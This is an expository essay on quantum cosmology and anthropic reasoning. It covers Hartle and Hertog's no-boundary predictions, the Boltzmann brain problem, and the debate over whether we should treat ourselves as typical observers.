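Hartle and Hertog must also choose how the data enter the calculation. In an infinite universe anything possible happens somewhere, so requiring that our data occur at least once cannot distinguish between values of Λ. If Hartle and Hertog applied this requirement to galaxies, every infinite history in which galaxies are possible would satisfy it, however rare the galaxies were. They therefore apply it only to data on the scale of our planet, which describe the Earth, its life, us and our instruments but leave out our measurements of Λ and Q. The probability of these data in a given galaxy plausibly does not depend on Λ or Q. For the data about nearby galaxies and the age of the universe, they instead calculate the joint probability of these data and each value of Λ and Q in our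 own Hubble volume.

They justify this choice partly by its result, which is to leave as much data as possible for selecting Λ and Q. The choice does not follow from the no-boundary state. Someone with the same theory and knowledge who put the galaxies on the other side would not get Weinberg's limit.

Hartle and Hertog put little weight on the numerical agreement with observation, writing that "the model is too simple for that". They emphasize two general conclusions instead. The first is that anthropic selection follows from ordinary conditional probability once observers are treated as physical systems inside the universe. The second is that the quantum state supplies the prior, which had to be guessed in earlier arguments.

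Hartle and Hertog simplify the model by ignoring histories in which different regions roll down different valleys, so every Hubble volume in a history has the same Λ and Q. The prediction then doesn't depend on which ordinary copy of our data is us, and they call their typicality assumption "moot" in this model.

### Where Boltzmann brains enter

Hartle and Hertog exclude Boltzmann brains in two places in the 2013 paper. In section V, they rule out that we are Boltzmann brains and give every remaining copy of our data an equal chance of being us. They call this the simplest assumption. In the summary, they assume that our data belong to a history that follows the classical laws of physics with high probability, and they add in footnote 23 that this means assuming we are not Boltzmann brains.

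Hartle and Hertog mention Boltzmann brains only in footnote 8 of the 2015 paper, in an appendix. They write that the brains cause no difficulty as long as we do not take ourselves to be typical of "deluded observers". In the main text, they assume that we are equally likely to be any copy of our data, which taken literally would include the brains. In practice, their calculation leaves the brains out, because they describe p_E as the probability that we evolved. They also mostly count copies at a single time, about 14 billion years after the Big Bang, whereas most brains would form in the far future. But a brain with our data would have records of a universe 14 billion years old whenever it formed, so by counting at that time they are also assuming which copies could be us.

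Neither paper works out what happens without the exclusion, but we can infer it from the box formula. Suppose that both histories last long enough that each is certain to contain at least one fluctuated copy of us, and that we count such copies. Both chances in the formula are then 1, whatever the number of boxes, and the probability that we see red falls from 99% back to 1%. We should therefore once again expect to observe whatever is most likely to occur.

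In the cosmological model, histories with little inflation would then again be favored by a factor of about exp(2.8 × 10^11), and the at-least-one rule would no longer select eternal inflation. The limit on Λ would also disappear, since a Boltzmann brain does not need a galaxy.

Adding more data would not obviously repair this. Consider the empty history in Page's version of Susskind's objection, which has a weight of about exp(10^122.44). Hartle and Hertog's ensemble does not contain it, because all their histories have at least about one e-fold of inflation driven by a field. In the empty history, a one-kilogram brain fluctuates into existence with a probability of exp(−10^69.4), and the exponent grows in proportion to the mass. A fluctuation as massive as our galaxy, about 10^42 kilograms, would have a probability of roughly exp(−10^111), which is far too large to offset the history's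 weight. If we added the empty history to the ensemble, it would therefore dominate even if we required our data to include a real galaxy. Hartle and Hertog's result depends on the exclusion, and for the reasons in the previous section, the exclusion is an assumption about us that does not follow from the no-boundary state.

### Hertog's quantum observer

Hertog has since included the observer in the calculation as a quantum subsystem of the universe, in *A Page-like Transition in Quantum Cosmology* (2026). He models the observer by the information in a temperature map of the microwave background. As the map becomes more detailed, the most probable history changes abruptly from one with little inflation to one that begins in the regime of eternal inflation. "Page-like" refers to Page's work on black holes, in which the entropy of the escaping radiation rises at first and then starts to fall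 partway through the evaporation. Bianchi, Cacciatori and colleagues summarise Hertog's result in *Black Holes, Gravitational Waves and Space-Time Singularities (Lemaître Conference 2024)* (2026).

In slides from a talk in Rome, Hertog (2024) credits the idea to his 2011 work with Hartle and Hawking. The idea agrees with the estimate above, in which eternal inflation is favored only if our data contain enough information.

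In *Old-fashioned Observer-centric Quantum Cosmology*, a talk given in Lausanne in May, Hertog (2026) connects the transition to Boltzmann brains. If the observer is described simply, the history with little inflation dominates, and Hertog labels the result a "Boltzmann Brain" in de Sitter space. With a more refined description, long inflation can dominate. The switch always happens at the threshold of eternal inflation, though Hertog claims only that "some models" predict a long period of inflation for our universe. Because the data need not involve life, Hertog regards the method as ordinary quantum mechanics, without the ambiguities of an anthropic principle added from outside.

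This gives detailed data a larger role than in the 2015 essay, but it does not replace the assumption that we are not Boltzmann brains. A detailed map makes small histories improbable only if they have few chances to produce it. In a de Sitter space that lasts forever and actually fluctuates, a brain with a memory of the same map would eventually form.

Hertog describes Maldacena as "lukewarm" about the proposal. One open question is whether the no-boundary state behaves as expected when inflation is eternal, because quantum corrections may be important in that case. In *The no boundary density matrix* (2024), Ivo, Li and Maldacena say that such corrections could conceivably produce a new peak in the probability. They say that physicists need to understand this before they can tell whether selection by observers works.

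Including an observer can also change the weights themselves. *Sphere amplitudes and observing the universe's size* (2025) finds that, once a simplified theory of gravity includes an observer, the no-boundary state prefers neither small universes nor large ones. Nobody has yet shown that the same holds for realistic inflation. If it did, there would be no preference for short inflation to overcome.

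### Whether the no-boundary state gives probabilities at all

Abdalla and colleagues argue that conditioning on observers cannot fix the traditional weights, because these weights make it overwhelmingly probable that a universe with observers lacks everything else, such as other stars and planets. Hertog can reply that we should condition on those too, since we see them. This reply works only if the extra data make small histories improbable enough and copies of the data produced by fluctuations do not count.

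Their more basic objection is that the norm cancels the weights. Abdalla and colleagues calculate the norm by adding up geometries bounded by two copies of the universe. The main contribution comes from two separate caps, one closing off each copy. The traditional weight is the square of the number one cap contributes, so dividing it by the norm leaves a probability of almost 1. Only geometries that join the copies could change this, and in their model of inflation these contribute a negligible relative correction of about exp(−24π²/V).

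If this is right, the box formula cannot be applied. It requires third-person probabilities that add up to 1 over mutually exclusive histories, so red and blue histories cannot both have a probability of nearly 1. The steep preference for small Q, which restored Weinberg's argument, would also disappear.

The calculation also suggests a problem that extends beyond the no-boundary proposal. By the same reasoning, any closed universe would turn into any other with a probability of almost 1. Abdalla and colleagues point out that this contradicts even the simplest quantum experiments, and they conclude that physicists need to change how they assign quantum states to universes. One possible change is to count only geometries that connect the two universes in question. This makes different universes distinguishable, but the no-boundary state then gives every universe a probability of zero because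 it has no boundary to connect to anything.

A physicist could then choose another starting state. Abdalla and colleagues expect that a tiny spherical universe would reproduce the traditional weights, which would let Hartle and Hertog keep their calculations. But they would have to choose that state by hand, and Hartle and Hawking proposed the no-boundary state to avoid such a choice.

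## The case for treating ourselves as typical observers

Hartle and Hertog's calculation works only if we are exceptions among the observers who share our data. Many cosmologists object that we should reason as if we were typical unless we have evidence that we are not. They have argued about this with Hartle and Srednicki since 2007, when the two published *Are We Typical?*

### Whether observers unlike us count

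Hartle and Srednicki imagine two theories of how intelligent life develops. Theory A predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter, who far outnumber humans because Jupiter is much larger than Earth. Theory B predicts no such beings. If A is true, humans are not typical of the intelligent beings in the solar system. Hartle and Srednicki think it would be absurd to reject A for that reason, without looking at Jupiter.

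Someone who rejects A reasons that they turned out to be human but might have been a Jovian, which would have been far more likely if A were true. This would be correct if somebody had drawn one being at random from the whole solar system, but nobody did. Humans noticed that they exist, and they would have done so whether or not Jovians existed. Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as if a random draw had taken place when there is no evidence of one. They add that if noticing you are human were a draw, their own paper, with its two human authors, would count as two draws and the evidence against Jovians would be squared.

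Suppose there are 7 billion humans, A predicts 10^12 Jovians, and we start with equal belief in A and B. The probability we should give to Jovians depends on which of three rules we use:

- The self-sampling assumption, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated, is that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class. If the class is every intelligent being in the solar system, we had a 0.7% chance of being human under A and a 100% chance under B.
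- The self-indication assumption is that we should believe a theory more, in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. A predicts about 144 times as many observers as B. People who accept this assumption usually combine it with self-sampling.
- Under the at-least-one rule, we ask only how probable it is that our data occur somewhere. Our data include the number of humans but nothing about Jovians, so both theories do equally well.

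| Rule | Belief in Jovians before we learn that we are human | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 50% | 0.7% |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 99.3% | 50% |
| At-least-one rule | 50% | 50% |

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, use the self-indication assumption to answer Hartle and Srednicki. They defend the principle of mediocrity, under which we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence otherwise. They point out that this principle doesn't require us to reject A, because a higher prior belief in A can offset the low chance of being human.

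Garriga and Vilenkin admit that the self-indication assumption is controversial. Suppose one theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and another predicts ten. Someone who accepts the assumption should favour the first theory by a trillion to one. They should also keep believing it after almost any experiment that seems to refute it, because fraud or error would be a more likely explanation for the result. Bostrom calls this the presumptuous philosopher problem.

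The self-indication assumption also weakens the case against Boltzmann brains. The earlier theory T has one ordinary observer and a million brains who share our data, so the assumption favours it by a million to one over a rival without brains. If ξ is uniform, an orderly second then counts against T by the same factor, which only cancels this initial advantage. So someone who uses the assumption to answer the Jupiter example can no longer cite the sky's continued order as a reason to reject T.

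Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes dropping both assumptions. Neal objects that self-sampling gives an answer that depends on an arbitrary choice of a class of observers. In the Jupiter example, a class of only humans would leave the probability of Jovians at 50%. Under his own rule, you take into account everything you remember, but only as the fact that someone in the universe has exactly these memories. This is the at-least-one rule applied to one person's memories instead of humanity's records. When exact duplicates are unlikely, it gives the same results as the two assumptions together, for the same reason that the box model gives volume weighting when observers are rare.

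Self-sampling without self-indication also leads to the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed. About 10^11 people have lived so far. Suppose we think humanity is equally likely to total 2 × 10^11 people or 10^14. If we are a random sample of all humans who will ever live, our exact place in the birth order is 500 times more probable with the smaller total. We should then be almost certain that humanity will end fairly soon, even with no new evidence about dangers such as wars or asteroids. The self-indication assumption cancels this shift, which is the main reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

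Neal's rule cancels the shift too. But *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) argues that dropping the assumption that we are typical does not defeat the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument, because any assumption about how typical we are still yields a prediction. The paper instead examines how we should represent ignorance with probabilities.

Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, argues that unrestricted self-sampling leads to solipsism, the belief that only I exist. Self-sampling penalises every theory in proportion to its number of distinguishable observers, so a theory with one observer does best. About 109 billion humans have lived, so even someone who initially gave solipsism a one-in-a-billion chance would end up about 99% sure of it. Lacki concludes that we cannot apply the doomsday argument to ourselves, although an outsider who picked a human at random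 could use it. Hartle and Srednicki draw the same distinction when they ask whether anyone made a selection.

These objections do not affect premise 2 of the Boltzmann brain argument, which concerns only observers with exactly our data. A Jovian has different data, and so does a human born a thousand years from now. Garriga and Vilenkin also say that the ideal reference class contains only observers with identical information, and that physicists use wider classes because nobody can calculate in that much detail. The objections do count against the simpler version of the argument, which treats our not being Boltzmann brains as the lucky result of a random draw.

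### Whether experiments need typicality

Lacki grants that some kind of typicality seems necessary in a large universe, because otherwise we could not learn anything about it from observations. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) make this argument against Hartle and Srednicki in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*. Suppose theory 1 gives an electron a 1% chance of ending up with spin up in an experiment, and theory 2 gives it 99%. We run the experiment once and find spin up. If ours is the only laboratory, this favours theory 2 by 99 to 1.

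Suppose that 1,000 laboratories across the universe run the same experiment. Under theory 1, the probability that at least one of them finds spin up is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. Under theory 2, it is practically 100%. Someone who uses the at-least-one rule therefore has no reason to prefer either theory, whether we find spin up or spin down.

Repeating the experiment helps only if we know how many laboratories there are. Under theory 1, ten spin-up results in a row have a probability of 10^-20 in any one laboratory. Such a run is decisive evidence against theory 1 if there are 1,000 laboratories, but with 10^22 laboratories it would almost certainly happen somewhere. Bousso and colleagues conclude that the rule "would put an end to experimental science". They also point out that a physicist who followed it should avoid building a second laboratory, since that would make the results from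 both less conclusive.

The forum post *Anthropics* points out that Neal's rule is also inconsistent over time if we may have identical copies. Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or 1,000, with equal probability. Someone has your memories in either case, so you start at 50%. Every copy then tosses a coin ten times. The probability that at least one copy gets the sequence you saw is 1 in 1,024 if there is one copy, and about 62% if there are 1,000. Your belief that there are 1,000 copies therefore rises to 99.8%, whatever sequence you see. Since you could predict this rise before the tosses, you should have been at 99.8% already. Neal avoids this problem by limiting the rule to universes too small to contain exact duplicates, but the Boltzmann brain problem arises in universes that do contain them.

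In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle agree that the analysis of every laboratory experiment assumes some kind of typicality. If ξ is uniform over all the laboratories that run the experiment, the probability that we find spin up under theory 1 is again 1%, however many laboratories there are. If ξ is uniform only over the laboratories that have already found spin up, we can't use our first result to distinguish the theories, because all of those laboratories share it. But we can use our next result, because the probability of finding spin up again is still 1% under theory 1 and 99% under theory 2.

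Srednicki and Hartle deny that this commits them to typicality among Boltzmann brains. The laboratories in the example are all in the same physical situation, so we have no reason to favour some over others. Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers are in different situations, so ξ can weight them differently, although Carroll's objection to such a ξ still applies.

This reply changes their 2007 position that we should not calculate as though we had been selected at random. In the later paper they stop relying on the at-least-one rule in a very large universe and allow calculations that treat our laboratory as a random one. They still hold that typicality is an assumption that physicists may adopt in one case and reject in another. In 2007 they had already allowed physicists to assume a distribution for our location, provided they stated it as a hypothesis.

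Bousso and colleagues justify the assumption of typicality by its success. If it were wrong, they argue, we would not have been able to test theories so well by relying on it. This is a good reason to assume typicality among laboratories, but it doesn't extend to Boltzmann brains. If we had been typical of a population made up mostly of Boltzmann brains, we would expect our experiments to have dissolved into disorder long ago.

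Garriga and Vilenkin's justification has a similar limit. They argue that if everyone in a class bets according to the probabilities for that class, more of them will win than lose. If theory 1 is true, about 990 of 1,000 laboratories will find spin down and correctly favour it. But if a million brains and one ordinary observer all bet on disorder, the brains will win and the ordinary observer, the only one who survives to do any science, will lose.

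### Whether the probabilities must add up to one

Page (2007) argues in *Typicality Defended* that the at-least-one rule is flawed because its probabilities for different observations can add up to more than one. Page (2008), in *Typicality Derived*, illustrates this with two copies of an observer who each toss two fair coins and count the heads. Neither copy can tell which one it is.

| Number of heads | Probability that a given copy sees it | Probability that at least one copy sees it |
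|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 7/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 7/16 |
| Total | 1 | 13/8 |

The last column adds up to more than 1 because the two copies can see different numbers. But each copy sees only one number. Page therefore proposes a normalization principle, under which a theory must assign a probability to every possible observation, and these probabilities must add up to 1.

If we accept this principle, observers unlike us affect the probability of our observation. Suppose one region of the universe contains an observer who sees what we see, and 999 regions contain observers who see something else. Both observations are certain to occur, but if we treat all the regions equally, ours has a probability of only 0.001. Similarly, a theory that predicts many brains with disordered experiences makes our observation less probable. Page agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that nobody selected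 us at random and that a theory can be right even if it makes us atypical. But he thinks we may calculate as if we had been selected at random. Physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation already do something similar when they calculate the probability of finding themselves in one branch, even though they believe that all the branches exist.

Page also argues that the at-least-one rule gives an unfair advantage to theories of a vast and varied universe. The extreme case is the theory that everything exists. It is very simple, and it implies that every possible observation occurs somewhere, so under this rule no observation could count against it.

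Page (2009) goes further in *The Born Rule Dies* and argues that quantum mechanics needs a new rule. Born's rule gives the probability of a measurement result from the quantum state, and it works when the possible results exclude one another. Page argues that it cannot give probabilities for observations in a universe with copies of the observer. He assumes that an observation has zero probability if it occurs nowhere, and that two observations are equally probable if they occur equally often.

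A universe with two copies of an observer shows the difficulty. The probability of result 1 must be 1 if both copies see result 1, 0 if both see result 2, and 1/2 if one copy sees each. It must be 1/2 whichever copy sees which result, and also in every quantum superposition of those two arrangements. But Born's rule gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the whole universe. Any such question that gives the right probabilities in the first two cases has a certain answer, yes or no, in at least one of the states where the probability should be 1/2.

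Srednicki and Hartle agree that the probabilities of our observations must add up to one and that the quantum state alone does not determine them. They deny that Born's rule has failed. In their view, it gives the third-person probabilities, which ξ then turns into first-person ones. They identify one of Page's proposed replacements with a ξ that is uniform over all observers. The disagreement about Born's rule is therefore mostly about whether to call the additional assumption a change to quantum mechanics.

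Normalization is a good reason not to use the at-least-one rule when different copies can see different things. (The box model avoids the problem because each history has only one colour.) But normalization does not imply typicality, because first-person probabilities add up to one for any ξ whose weights add up to one. In Page's example with 1,000 regions, we could give half the weight to the region that matches our observation and divide the rest among the other 999. Each of the two observations would then have a probability of 0.5. Page treats the regions equally because he assumes that nothing else important distinguishes their observers. Srednicki and Hartle deny this assumption in the case of brains.

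### Whether observations can test typicality

If typicality is an assumption, we might hope to test it as Srednicki and Hartle recommend, by comparing frameworks. Azhar (2015), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, does this for a toy universe of several domains, each red or blue. Each domain has a probability p of containing observers. A theory specifies the colour of every domain, and our data are that observers exist who see red. Azhar combines each theory with different choices of ξ and gives all the frameworks the same prior probability, so the best framework is the one that makes our data most probable.

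With three domains, some of the results are:

| Theory | We are typical of | Probability of our data | Value if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red domain | Observers who see red | p | 0.50 |
| Two red domains | All observers | ⅔[1 − (1 − p)³] | 0.58 |
| First two domains red | Observers in the first two domains | p(2 − p) | 0.75 |
| Two red domains | Observers who see red | p(2 − p) | 0.75 |
| All domains red | Observers who see red | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 0.88 |

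Azhar takes the principle of mediocrity to mean that we are typical of all observers who see red. For any one theory, no other assumption does better. But if the theory can vary too, another framework sometimes does better. With one red domain and p = 0.5, for example, mediocrity does worse than either of the next two frameworks in the table. Azhar concludes that we should find the best framework first and infer from it how typical we are.

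Neither result is strong evidence about typicality. Mediocrity does best for a fixed theory almost by definition, because everyone in its reference class already sees red. When it does worse, it is paired with a theory that has fewer red domains than the competing theory, and with the same two red domains it does at least as well. Azhar points out that with Boltzmann brains, mediocrity may make our present data most probable but also predicts that our future measurements will be disordered. Only later observations can therefore count against it, as in the example of the orderly second.

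Assuming that we are typical observers can also affect predictions that physicists could check. In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, Azhar (2016) considers how many kinds of particle make up most of the dark matter. In simple models that take the measured total density as given, typicality predicts several kinds, while some forms of atypicality predict one. Without that measurement, typicality predicts one kind and atypicality can predict several. So if physicists found that one kind dominates, either assumption could explain it, depending on whether the model included the measured density.

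Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, thinks evidence for typicality is easy to find, although Hartle and Srednicki had written that no observational data support it. Simpson suggests comparing your blood type, hair colour and country of birth with figures for the world's population. You will probably find that you mostly belong to the larger groups. If you forgot where you were born, you should therefore consider populous countries more likely. Simpson argues that the same would apply to human colonies on other planets, and then to civilisations that evolved independently, since it should not matter how the population came to be spread out.

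From this, Simpson derives a version of the doomsday argument that puts humanity's extinction risk at about 0.2% a year, or 13% over this century. The self-indication assumption does not cancel this version, because a universe can have more observers by having more civilisations instead of larger ones. This relies on Simpson's assumption that the total number of observers does not depend on how large civilisations grow, so larger civilisations must be fewer in number. If the number of civilisations did not depend on their size, the self-indication assumption would again favour larger ones.

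The data about humans support treating ourselves as typical humans, which Hartle and Srednicki have little reason to dispute. Extending typicality to other planets is less secure. Hartle and Srednicki mention Christiaan Huygens, who argued in 1698 that the other planets should resemble the Earth and have inhabitants and something like water. His reasoning turned out to be a poor guide to the solar system. To cover Boltzmann brains, Simpson's argument would also have to extend from observers who evolved elsewhere to observers who never evolved. Population figures cannot support that extension, because a Boltzmann brain with our data would remember the same blood type, country of birth and population figures.
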